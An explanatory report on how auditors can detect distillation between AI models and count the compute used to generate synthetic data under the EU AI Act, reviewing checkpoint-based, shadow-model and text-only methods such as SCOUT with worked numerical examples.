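# Detecting Distillation and Documenting Synthetic Data for AI Compute Reporting

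## What an auditor has to prove before data-generation compute can be counted

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can give a smaller model much of a large model's ability without repeating the large model's training. The teacher may be the developer's own older model or a competitor's product that the developer pays to query. Synthetic data is training data that a model generated, whoever owns the model.

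Distillation matters to regulators because some rules classify AI models by the amount of computation used to make them. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for models above 10^25 FLOP, and the total includes computation used to generate synthetic data. Developers estimate that total themselves. An auditor may be an official, a contractor or a rival company. To check the developer's estimate, the auditor has to find out whether the model was trained on a teacher model's outputs and how much computation the teacher used to generate them.

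### The forms distillation takes

In its classic form, distillation copies probabilities. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The developer runs the teacher over a body of text, stores these probabilities, and adjusts the student until its own come close. Write p_T(v | x) for the teacher's probability of token v after the preceding text x, and p_S(v | x) for the student's. Training then minimises

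−Σ_v p_T(v | x) · log p_S(v | x)

added up over all positions in the text. The text can be entirely human-written, so the teacher need not write a word. But the developer does need the teacher's probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model usually return text and at most a few of the top probabilities. This form therefore suits a developer who owns the teacher, or who can download its weights (the learned numbers, also called parameters, that make up a model).

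Distillation from a competitor's closed model more often uses only the model's text output. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, stores the answers and fine-tunes the student on them, which means training it further so that it becomes more likely to produce those answers. If the teacher's output includes a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps before the final answer, the developer can train on that too. Developers commonly generate several answers to each prompt and discard those that fail a check, such as code that does not run, but a discarded answer takes as much computation to generate as a kept one of the same length.

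A teacher can also grade. The student writes answers, the teacher scores them or picks the better of two, and the developer trains the student towards the ones that scored well. The student receives only scores or preferences from the teacher, so it may learn the teacher's standards for a good answer without training on any text the teacher wrote. In that case, an auditor who searches the training set for teacher text will find none.

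### The European counting rule

Under the European rule, the computation behind a model includes activities meant to enhance its capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". This wording comes from *Recital 111*, as published by the European Commission. Recitals are part of a law's preamble and guide how courts read its articles. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets or will meet that threshold, and may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model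 against theft.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) explains which compute to count. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

Under paragraph 118 of the annex, the wide, cumulative count applies only when the question is whether a model carries systemic risk. A separate and much lower test, set at 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Only compute that directly updates the model's own parameters counts towards that test, so a teacher's generation compute is excluded. For the systemic-risk test, set at 10^25 FLOP, the general rule in paragraph 119 is that providers should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute,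 to the model's capabilities.

Paragraph 120 applies this to synthetic data. If the data are not publicly accessible, the developer must count the forward passes (runs of the network from input to output) that generated them, including those for data it discarded. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because the selection needed all 100. The paragraph does not distinguish by who owns the teacher model or the hardware it ran on. On a plain reading, a developer who bought answers from a competitor has to count operations that took place in the competitor's data centre, which the developer cannot measure directly.

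Paragraph 122 then lists compute that providers may leave out. This includes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, on the ground that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Providers may also omit the compute used to train a parent model for distillation or a reward model (a model built to score answers), as well as compute for evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and failed data-generation experiments whose results they discard.

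The exemption for failed experiments fits poorly with the 100-sample example. Ninety rejected samples count if their batch also supplied ten good ones, but a whole batch that the developer abandons as a failed experiment does not. An auditor who finds deleted data would therefore have to know why the developer deleted it.

The annex also does not mention the passes a teacher runs to grade a student's answers. The general rule in paragraph 119 seems to cover them, since grading contributes to the student's capabilities and the exemption for reward models applies to training one, not using one. The same reasoning would cover the passes a teacher runs to supply probabilities for existing text. Both conclusions are inferences, and a provider could dispute them.

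Under paragraph 121, a developer who builds on existing weights, for instance by starting a new model from them, must include the compute that trained those weights, but a developer who trains a fresh student on the same model's answers need not. Technology's Legal Edge's commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) counts the original model's compute for both distillation and quantization (storing the same weights at lower precision). That is defensible for quantization, which reuses the weights, but paragraph 122 contradicts it for distillation. So an auditor who notices that a student resembles another model still has to rule out that the student started as a copy of it.

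The counting rule appears to be unchanged since the Commission first published it. In May 2026, the Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still showed the original date and no notice of a revision. The Digital Omnibus is a regulation that amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists its changes as postponed duties for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement, and does not list a new compute threshold.

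The threshold looks more likely to change than the counting method. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission could change the figure without reopening the Act, because Article 51, in the version at ai-act-law.eu, allows amendment by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A higher threshold would change which student models matter, but an auditor would still have to do the same calculation.

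### Five facts

To add a teacher's generation work to a student's total under paragraphs 120 and 122, an auditor has to establish:

1. that the developer trained the student on a model's outputs;
2. which model produced them;
3. that the data were not publicly accessible;
4. how many tokens the teacher generated, discarded ones included;
5. how many FLOP each token cost.

An auditor can prove that a student model learned from model outputs without identifying the teacher model that produced them. The public web contains a lot of model-written text, so a student trained on ordinary web pages will have absorbed some of it. The auditor needs to know which model was the teacher to calculate the compute as well as to assign blame. Developers often release families of models that differ in size but write in a similar style. An auditor who picks a 500-billion-parameter model when the real teacher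 was a 50-billion-parameter model from the same family will overstate the compute about tenfold.

Public accessibility is hard to prove because it depends on the data's history and leaves no trace in the student model. Suppose one developer buys a million answers from a teacher model and keeps them private, while another downloads the same answers from a public repository. If they train in the same way, the two students could be identical, yet only the first developer must count the generation compute. The annex also sets no date on which accessibility matters, so a developer who publishes a private dataset after training could at least argue for dropping its generation compute from the total.

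The number of tokens is similarly hard to prove. Discarded samples never enter the student's training, so examining the student can't reveal how many there were. Even an auditor with the complete training set would see the ten kept samples but not the ninety rejected ones. Prompts matter too, because the teacher has to process each one before answering, and processing a long prompt can take more compute than generating a short answer.

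For the cost of each token, the European Commission supplies a formula for training from which an auditor can derive one for generation. The training compute of some dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, is approximately

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. By the usual accounting, the forward pass makes up a third of this, or 2 · P for each token. The remaining two thirds go to the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Generation needs only the forward pass, so

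C_generation ≈ 2 · P_teacher · G

where G is the number of tokens that the teacher processed, prompts included. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those P_teacher has to be the active fraction. Owners of closed models often publish neither figure.

Providers may also estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. In one of the European Commission's examples, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation come to about 10^23 FLOP. The method works for generation as well as training, so a developer who ran the teacher on its own machines does not need to count tokens, but it does not help a developer who bought the teacher's answers.

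A hypothetical example shows how much total compute depends on discarded output. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. One trillion of those tokens come from a private run of a 500-billion-parameter teacher, which uses 10^12 FLOP per token, excluding prompt processing. If the developer kept everything the teacher generated, generation adds 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 7.3 × 10^24. If the developer kept only one token in ten, the training set is the same size, but the teacher generated ten trillion tokens, so generation adds 10^25 FLOP and the total is 1.63 × 10^25.

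Smaller distillation operations, including many that would anger a competitor, add very little to reported compute. A million reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each, from the same teacher, would take 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute used in the student's training run. Even if the developer had discarded nine traces for every one it kept, the total would be below 1%.

Paragraph 123 lets providers use any estimation method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure and they document their assumptions and uncertainties. A reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be within the permitted error even if the true total were on the other side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Both totals in the invented case lie outside that range, so a rough estimate of the teacher's share would be enough to classify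 the model, but an auditor would need a much more accurate estimate if the total were closer to the threshold.

### What an auditor may be able to see

An auditor's access determines which of the five facts they can prove. The kinds of access below are listed roughly from least to most intrusive, though a developer might well hand over training data but refuse to release weights.

| Access | What it allows |
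|---|---|
| Text only | Putting questions to the student and comparing its answers with those of possible teachers |
| Likelihoods | Measuring the probability that the student assigns to a given text, usually as average loss per token |
| Weights | Running the student without restriction, computing likelihoods for any text, and comparing its parameters with those of a suspected parent |
| Earlier checkpoints | Comparing the student with a saved version of itself from before the suspected distillation |
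| Training data | Searching for a teacher's text, counting the kept tokens, and looking for the same data in public collections |
| Internal records | Tracing prompts, discarded samples, payments to a teacher's owner, and hardware use |

A competitor with a complaint usually has text, and perhaps some likelihoods. If the developer has released the student model openly, outsiders also have its weights, but they rarely have a checkpoint from the right moment. Text, likelihoods, weights and checkpoints mainly help show whether the developer used a teacher model and which one. An auditor needs the training data or the records to establish public accessibility and the number of tokens kept. Discarded tokens appear only in the records of the developer or of the company that ran the teacher.

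Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may require a provider to produce documentation and further information, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. If the replies fall short, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The European Commission notes that providers already have to keep technical documentation on their training data and computational resources, so there should be records to request. Verifying the answers is harder. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research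 Centre, covers the difficulty of verifying training runs, including those that developers declare.

Researchers and regulators disagree about where the proof should come from. Some would look for it in the student's behaviour. Others would have the teacher's owner supply it, from usage logs or from a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) in the teacher's output. Still others would rely on the developer's documentation, while sceptics doubt that any of these will produce a number fit for a compute report.

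## Testing whether training moved a model towards one teacher's outputs

One way to identify a teacher from a student's behaviour is to compare the student with a copy from before the training. Training on a teacher's answers makes a model more likely to produce similar text, and an auditor who has the earlier copy can measure that change. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on this idea. The test ranked the right teacher first for all 19 students in the main controlled experiment and for seven publicly released models. It did much worse when the auditor did not know whether the candidates included the right teacher.

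### Why a direct comparison fails

The test adapts membership inference, a method for assessing whether a developer trained a model on particular data. The usual evidence is the model's loss on a text. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token given the text before it. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so a low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

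A low loss on a text is weak evidence by itself that the model was trained on it. Any competent language model assigns a low loss to predictable text, such as a list of the months, whatever documents its developer used. Stronger forms of membership inference correct for this with reference models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes the Likelihood Ratio Attack, in which the tester trains some reference models with the text and others without it, then compares the suspect model's loss with the losses in both groups.

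An auditor looking for distillation rarely has the training text, but can put the same questions, called probe prompts, to every model in a candidate pool (the set of possible teachers) and compute the student's loss on their answers. Rawat and colleagues found that picking the candidate whose answers had the lowest loss identified the teacher less often than chance. With four candidates, guessing would be right a quarter of the time, but this rule was right for only two of 19 students, and for only three when the probe prompts were the same ones that had produced the training data. These results suggest that the loss mostly reflected how predictable each candidate's writing was.

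Comparing the texts directly worked somewhat better. Comparing short word sequences in the student's and each candidate's answers correctly identified the teachers of nine of the 19 students. Comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) identified the teachers of eight. But these methods did well only on students of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which puts numbered step headings in its solutions. Llama had taught seven of the 19 students, so always guessing Llama would have been right seven times.

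### Subtracting what the model already did

Rawat and colleagues measure the loss twice. For an answer T(x) that candidate T gives to prompt x, the score is

f = −[L_S(T(x)) − L_R(T(x))]

where L_S is the loss under the student and L_R the loss under a reference checkpoint, an earlier version of the student, ideally from just before the suspected distillation. A positive score means that the candidate's answer became more predictable between the two versions. Whatever made the text easy or hard for both versions cancels out.

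Here is an example with invented losses for three candidates, averaged over many prompts:

| Candidate | Loss under the student | Loss under the reference | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.95 | 1.31 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

The scores suggest that B was the teacher, because the student's loss fell most on B's answers. If the losses use natural logarithms, a fall of 0.36 means that the student gives a typical token in B's answers about 1.43 times its earlier probability, compared with 1.15 times for C and 1.08 for A. The small rises for A and C are unsurprising, since training on one model's worked solutions tends to make other models' worked solutions more predictable too. An auditor who looked only at the student's losses after training would wrongly pick A, whose plain style was easy to predict before any distillation.

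The margin is the gap between the top two scores, here 0.36 − 0.14 = 0.22. An auditor who knows that the pool contains the teacher can ignore the margin and name the top candidate. If the pool may not contain the teacher, the top score alone is not enough, because some candidate will score highest even if none of them was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore require the margin to reach a threshold, which they set using students whose teachers they know. A threshold of 0.067 gave the most correct decisions on their controlled students.

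B's margin is well above that. If B were the teacher but the auditor had left it out of the pool, C would lead A by 0.06. That is just under the threshold, so the auditor would correctly name no teacher. With a threshold of 0.05, the auditor would wrongly name C.

A significance test then checks whether the margin could be due to a lucky choice of prompts. The auditor measures how much the margin varies from prompt to prompt and tests whether its average exceeds the threshold by more than this variation would explain. The test is stricter when the auditor has picked the leader from a larger pool of candidates. A detection also requires the same candidate to pass on two separate sets of prompts. A very small p-value means that another sample of similar prompts would probably give the same result, but the threshold itself could still be wrong.

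To use this method, an auditor needs only likelihoods from two versions of the student and ordinary text from the candidate teachers, not the training data or the teachers' weights. Rawat and colleagues ran most of their evaluations on two Nvidia H200 chips, so cost is unlikely to stop a regulator from using the method on models of the size they tested.

### Naming a teacher known to be in the pool

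For the controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues started with four open models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They made copies of these models and trained each copy on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers: Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from one of two collections of maths and reasoning problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 and s1. Of the 24 resulting students, they kept the 19 that scored higher than their starting model on maths benchmarks. They also added Google's Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students, as a fourth candidate teacher.

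The researchers took the probe prompts from the collection that the student had not trained on, and cut all answers to 2,048 tokens so that length would not reveal the teacher. The true teacher ranked first for all 19 students, and did so again when they replaced the maths questions with programming tasks. The test therefore seems to detect a broader shift towards the teacher's way of writing, and does not depend on the student having memorised particular answers.

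The seven public models are a harder and more realistic case. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained six of them on outputs of its reasoning model, R1. A separate research team trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on data from R1. Rawat and colleagues did not know the full training procedures behind these models, and they used a pool of ten candidates. R1 still ranked first for all seven models on both sets of prompts. Overlap in word sequences alone identified R1 only a third of the time, but it did so every time after they subtracted the reference checkpoint's overlap.

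Very little distillation is enough to produce the signal. Rawat and colleagues saved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student after every 16 training examples and tested each version. After 32 examples, the true teacher ranked first, whichever of the three teachers they had used. The first 16 had left the student unchanged because training began with a near-zero step size, so in effect a single batch of 16 examples produced the result. The conditions were favourable, though, because distillation was the only difference between the student and its reference checkpoint. A commercial model might also have gone through months of other training since its reference checkpoint.

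This sensitivity helps an auditor find out whether distillation happened at all, but it also means the auditor can learn almost nothing from a positive result about how much distillation took place. Even with the 500-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier example, generating 32 answers of 2,048 tokens each would take only about 6.6 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the European threshold.

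Hidden reasoning undermines the test more than small quantities of data do. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. On the s1 problems, it averaged 5,086 words, compared with 284 for the final answers alone. When Rawat and colleagues scored only R1's final answers, R1 did not rank first for any of the seven models. This is probably because these students had learned to begin with reasoning, so their training had not made an answer without reasoning more probable.

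This is a serious limitation, because companies that sell closed reasoning models often show only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. The teacher's owner could run the test with its own full traces, but an outside auditor could not. The problem may be smaller if the distiller also saw only answers, because the student would then have trained on the same kind of text the auditor can collect. The Llama 3.3 results give some support for this, since the test identified the model as the teacher of all seven of its students even though it produces no separate reasoning trace.

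A distiller can also tell the teacher to write differently. Rawat and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 with a template that substantially changes its usual style, trained four students on the results, and then ran the test with ordinary prompts. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50% (two of four students). They identified the teacher of a third student by first showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers, which brought the candidate's replies closer to the student's format. Four students are too few for a reliable error rate, but writing a custom prompt takes almost no effort, so auditors should expect distillers to use them.

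The choice of reference checkpoint also matters. Rawat and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct students of GPT-OSS against several references. The test identified the right teacher every time the reference was a model already tuned to follow instructions, even an older and larger one from the same family. It identified the wrong teacher every time the reference was a base model, which has had no such tuning. With a base model as the reference, the score includes everything that instruction tuning changed, which presumably hid GPT-OSS's contribution. This problem did not occur with students of Llama 3.3.

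In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran the method as a comparison for their own text-only test and also found that its results depended on the checkpoint used. They tested 12 public models that had been distilled from R1 and then trained further by various groups. On maths prompts, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models when it used a checkpoint from before the distillation, but of only three when it used one from just after. On conversation prompts, even with the earlier checkpoint, it identified R1 for either none or four of the 12, depending on the prompt set. The method's good results on programming tasks may therefore not extend far beyond technical subjects.

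Sometimes no suitable checkpoint is available. OpenAI has not published a close predecessor of its GPT-OSS models, so Rawat and colleagues call their findings about the models' origins highly uncertain.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for image models that does not need an earlier checkpoint. The auditor has the student's weights and can query the candidate teachers. To test an image classifier, the auditor trains a generator to make synthetic images that the student classifies confidently, then runs the student and the candidates on them. The auditor names the candidate whose output probabilities are closest to the student's. With 100 images, the method identified the correct teacher for 87% of students on the CIFAR-10 dataset, with four candidates, and 75% on ImageNet, with three. For ten text-to-image models,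 comparing images generated from an empty prompt identified every teacher when the auditor used 50 or more inputs. When the task was to give a yes/no answer for each of 30 teacher–student pairs, accuracy reached 86%, though always answering "no" would have scored 67%. The method can fail when the student's training gives the teacher's outputs less weight than the true labels. Shi and colleagues leave its extension to language models for future work.

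### Deciding whether the pool contains the teacher

In a real investigation, the developer may have used a teacher that is missing from the pool of candidates, or no teacher at all. To imitate this, Rawat and colleagues ran the test on each of the 19 students with the true teacher in the pool and again without it. With two sets of prompts, that gave 76 decisions. An auditor who always answered "no teacher found" would get 38 of them right.

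They also varied which students they used to set the threshold. In one version, they left out students built on the same starting model as the one under test, but included other students of the same teacher. In the other, they left out every student of the teacher under test.

| | New student, familiar teacher | New teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 63 of 76 (83%) | 46 of 76 (61%) |
| False positives with the true teacher removed | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

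A false positive here means that the test identified a substitute whose outputs were not used in training. With a new teacher, this happened for about a quarter of the students. Four of the five false positives were among the six students of GPT-OSS.

The threshold transfers badly because the size of the signal depends more on the teacher than on the student. GPT-OSS and Qwen-3-8B, which write out their reasoning, left large margins, and the test detected them in all 12 of their students. Llama 3.3 left small margins, and the test ranked it first for all seven of its students but detected it in only one. A threshold low enough to detect Llama in its students is too low for students of a reasoning teacher, because if the auditor removes that teacher from the pool, the best remaining candidate can still lead by enough to pass, as C did in the invented example when the threshold fell to 0.05.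 Rawat and colleagues note that they had only three teachers, so this explanation is tentative.

The same difficulty arose with the public models. At the 0.067 threshold from the controlled experiments, only 15 of 28 decisions were right. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold using six of the R1-trained models and tested the seventh, 26 of 28 were right, with no false positives. They missed only s1.1-32B. R1 ranked first for that model on both sets of prompts, but on one set its margin was 0.105, below the 0.176 threshold from the other six models. An auditor can expect this accuracy only if there are several confirmed students of the suspected teacher to calibrate against, and a newly released teacher may have none.

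Even if the 19 students were independent cases, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence. They are not independent, since they come from four starting models and three teachers. Every student had also learned from some teacher, even when that teacher was missing from the pool, so the trials do not measure how often the test would give a false positive for a model trained only on human-written text.

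Membership inference more broadly has a similar weakness. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) re-examines the Likelihood Ratio Attack on models whose developers have taken standard steps against overfitting, or fitting the training examples too closely. When the tester sets thresholds from reference models and assumes that few of the texts were in the training data, the share of positive results that are correct falls well below its earlier near-perfect level, though the scores still rank texts usefully. It is therefore unsurprising that the distillation test ranks candidates well but is less reliable for deciding whether the top one is good enough.

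### Testing one suspected teacher

An auditor who suspects one particular teacher can calibrate the test to that teacher instead of using the general threshold. *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) does this with shadow models, which the auditor trains for comparison with the suspect model. The auditor trains half of them on the teacher's reasoning and half on reference answers to the same questions, measures how well each one predicts the teacher's reasoning on each question, and then calculates which group the suspect model resembles more.

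In their experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the teacher, and the suspects and shadows all started from Llama-3.2-3B. They used 500 questions and 50 shadows of each kind. At a 5% false-positive rate, testing with a single question identified fewer than 10% of the distilled models. Adding up the evidence from all 500 questions separated the distilled models completely from the others. That many weak signals can add up to strong evidence also helps to explain why Rawat and colleagues could rank teachers so accurately by averaging over prompts.

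The result comes with a p-value that is easy to interpret:

p = (1 + number of independent shadows that score at least as high as the suspect) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of independent shadows. With 50 of them, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02. An auditor who wants stronger evidence has to train more shadows, and Chen and Du acknowledge that this may be expensive for the largest models.

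Their perfect score depends on the choice of independent models, which learned from reference answers rather than another model's reasoning. A model trained on a different teacher's reasoning would belong to neither group, but the test might well flag it as a student of the suspected teacher because it too had learned to write out reasoning. To accuse a developer of using a particular teacher, an auditor would also need shadow models trained on the outputs of alternative teachers.

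Chen and Du also assume that the suspect trained on the audit questions and went through the same training procedure as the shadows. Both are hard to establish from outside. The teacher's owner would take the audit questions from its usage logs. Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training weakened the evidence, especially when a different model did the paraphrasing. The test still flagged every suspect trained on paraphrased reasoning, but their scores moved into the gap between the two groups. Rawat and colleagues leave open which model their test would identify as the teacher if one model wrote the data and another rewrote it. They also tested only students that had a single teacher and trained on its outputs in the final stage, while commercial models may combine several teachers over several stages.

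Some teachers may also leave a mark that the auditor can look for directly. Rawat and colleagues found one in the individual characters that o1 and o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, use in their outputs. They made a copy of o1's answers and replaced every character in it outside the basic 128-character ASCII set, such as a bullet point, with an escape code. If a student has picked up o1's use of these characters, its loss should be higher on the copy than on the original, after subtracting the reference checkpoint's losses as before.

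The difference was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students that Rawat and colleagues had trained on o1's summarised reasoning and answers. As controls they used nine Llama and Gemma models that they did not expect to have learned from o1. Most showed a difference close to zero, but all three Gemma 3 models showed a statistically significant positive difference, the largest being 0.037. The highest confidence interval for a control ended at 0.047, just below the lowest for a distilled student, which began at 0.048. These figures come from only 100 prompts in one collection, and Rawat and colleagues treat the signature as a cue and not as proof. A distiller who knew about it could probably remove it by converting the characters before training.

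## Recognising a teacher from the student's text alone

A competitor who suspects distillation can often see only the student model's current text. The test in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* also needs likelihoods and an earlier version of the student, and using the wrong version can ruin the result. Other researchers argue that current text is enough to identify the teacher, because a student picks up its teacher's way of building sentences and keeps it through later training.

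The best evidence for this view comes from SCOUT, a text-only method developed by Jang and colleagues. In their main test, it identified the right teacher for all 12 public models, even though each had been trained further after distillation. In another test, they added close relatives of the teacher to the candidate pool, and it identified the right teacher for only one of seven models.

### Words and word classes

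Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that choosing the candidate whose answers most resemble the student's barely works as a way to identify the teacher. They trained students to summarise texts, answer questions or follow instructions. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on the outputs of five much larger open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They then compared each student's answers with each teacher's by shared words and closeness of meaning.

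A classifier that used only these similarity scores had an AUC of about 0.52. AUC is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen true match above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Measuring how much probability the teachers assigned to the students' text did not help much either. Gemma assigned a comparatively low probability to summaries its own student had written, although a teacher might be expected to assign such text a high probability.

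Parts of speech were more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "Let me check the total" and "Let us find an answer" both become verb, pronoun, verb, determiner, noun. This removes most of the subject matter and keeps the sentence structure. They trained a classifier to tell the teachers apart by the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech in the teachers' text, then applied it to the students' text.

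The classifier trained on word classes was right 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. A similar classifier trained on word sequences was right 44% to 68% of the time. The first classifier was more accurate on six of the seven datasets, by 2 to 13 percentage points. These accuracies come from the paper's results table, and its text gives slightly different ones. Switching from word sequences to word classes therefore helped less than training a classifier to learn what distinguishes the teachers from one another, which a plain similarity score doesn't measure.

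These accuracies are too low to support an accusation, and Wadhwa and colleagues call the practical implications "a bit unclear". Their classifier also has to pick one of the candidates, even if the real teacher isn't among them. They warn that further fine-tuning, or training on several teachers, might obscure the patterns.

### How SCOUT works

SCOUT uses the same kind of evidence but doesn't require training a classifier. The auditor gives the same prompts, usually 200, to the student and every candidate teacher, then takes the first 2,000 characters of each answer and tags every word and punctuation mark with its class. The auditor then counts each sequence of three, four or five consecutive tags.

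Formatting marks stay in the text, so the counts also reflect layout. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 stands out for headings such as "## Step 2" and Qwen-3-8B for phrases such as "First, let me". GPT-OSS-120B often drops subjects and articles, as in "Need third".

Next, the auditor averages the counts over all of a candidate's answers to build a profile of the patterns that recur, because a single answer shows only the patterns its question happened to bring out.

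Some patterns are common in everyone's writing and only add noise. To find them, the auditor works out what share of each candidate's profile a pattern takes up, and calculates

c = (standard deviation of the shares across candidates) / (average share)

A low c means that the candidates use the pattern at similar rates. SCOUT discards the 15% of patterns with the lowest values.

The auditor can now measure how far each of the student's answers is from each candidate's profile. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts. It is 0 if the patterns occur in the same proportions in both, and 1 if the answer and the profile share no patterns. Averaging over all prompts gives D(S, T), the distance between student S and candidate T.

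These distances are not yet comparable, because a candidate with a generic style will be close to almost any model. SCOUT therefore calibrates each distance against the distances between candidates. It treats the other candidates as if they were suspects and measures how far their answers are from T's profile. The calibrated score is

Z(S, T) = [D(S, T) − m(T)] / σ(T)

where m(T) is the other candidates' average distance from T, and σ(T) is the standard deviation of those distances over all candidates and prompts. The lowest score marks the candidate that the student is unusually close to.

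Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Candidate | Student's distance D | Other candidates' average m | Difference D − m | Spread σ | Score Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.38 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.10 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.48 | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.8 |

The student is closest to A by raw distance, but so are the other candidates. Subtracting their average distance puts C slightly ahead of B. But distances from C vary so much that a difference of 0.16 is unremarkable, and dividing by the spread leaves B as the best match.

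The auditor then looks at the gap between the two lowest scores, here −1.0 − (−1.5) = 0.5. If the gap is below a threshold, the auditor names no teacher. As in the checkpoint-based test, the auditor sets the threshold using students whose teachers are known, and a detection requires that the gap be statistically significant and that the same candidate score lowest on two sets of prompts.

### Models with further training after distillation

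Commercial developers rarely release a model straight after distillation. They may fine-tune it on other data, train it towards answers people prefer, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Jang and colleagues tested whether the teacher's patterns survive this further training, using the 12 public models on which they had also rerun the checkpoint-based test. All 12 descend from two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Only two of the 12 received more R1 answers in their later training.

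The pool contained R1 and nine other candidates. SCOUT ranked R1 first for all 12 descendants on each of four prompt sets, two of maths problems and two of general conversation. It also ranked R1 first for the two distilled parents, but ranked another candidate first for the two base models from before the distillation. This last result suggests that SCOUT detected R1's influence rather than a peculiarity of the underlying Qwen models.

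The same 12 descendants allow a direct comparison with other methods, two of which used a commercial language model to judge which candidate's style was most like the student's.

| Method | Correct on maths, two prompt sets | Correct on conversation, two prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Checkpoint-based test, checkpoint from before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
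| Checkpoint-based test, already distilled checkpoint | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Word-class classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12 and 11 | 0 and 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12 and 12 | 1 and 1 |

The third row shows how easily an auditor could choose the wrong checkpoint. If the checkpoint is already distilled, subtracting its losses removes the effect the auditor is looking for and leaves only the effect of later training. An outsider may not know when the distillation took place, and so may not be able to tell whether a checkpoint predates it.

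A suitable checkpoint still helps on maths. On individual maths prompts, the checkpoint-based test ranked R1 above every other candidate about 95% of the time, compared with 71% and 80% for SCOUT on the two sets. SCOUT makes up for this by averaging over prompts. With five prompts, it identified R1 for an average of 10.7 of the 12 descendants on one of the maths sets and 11.7 on one of the conversation sets. It identified R1 for all 12 with 100 maths prompts or 50 conversation prompts, few enough for anyone with paid access to the models to run.

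The perfect score is less general than it looks because all 12 models descend from the same teacher through just two parents, which makes them closer to two cases than to 12 independent ones. SCOUT also had to choose one of the ten candidates, so the test doesn't show how often it would have named R1 if it had been allowed to abstain.

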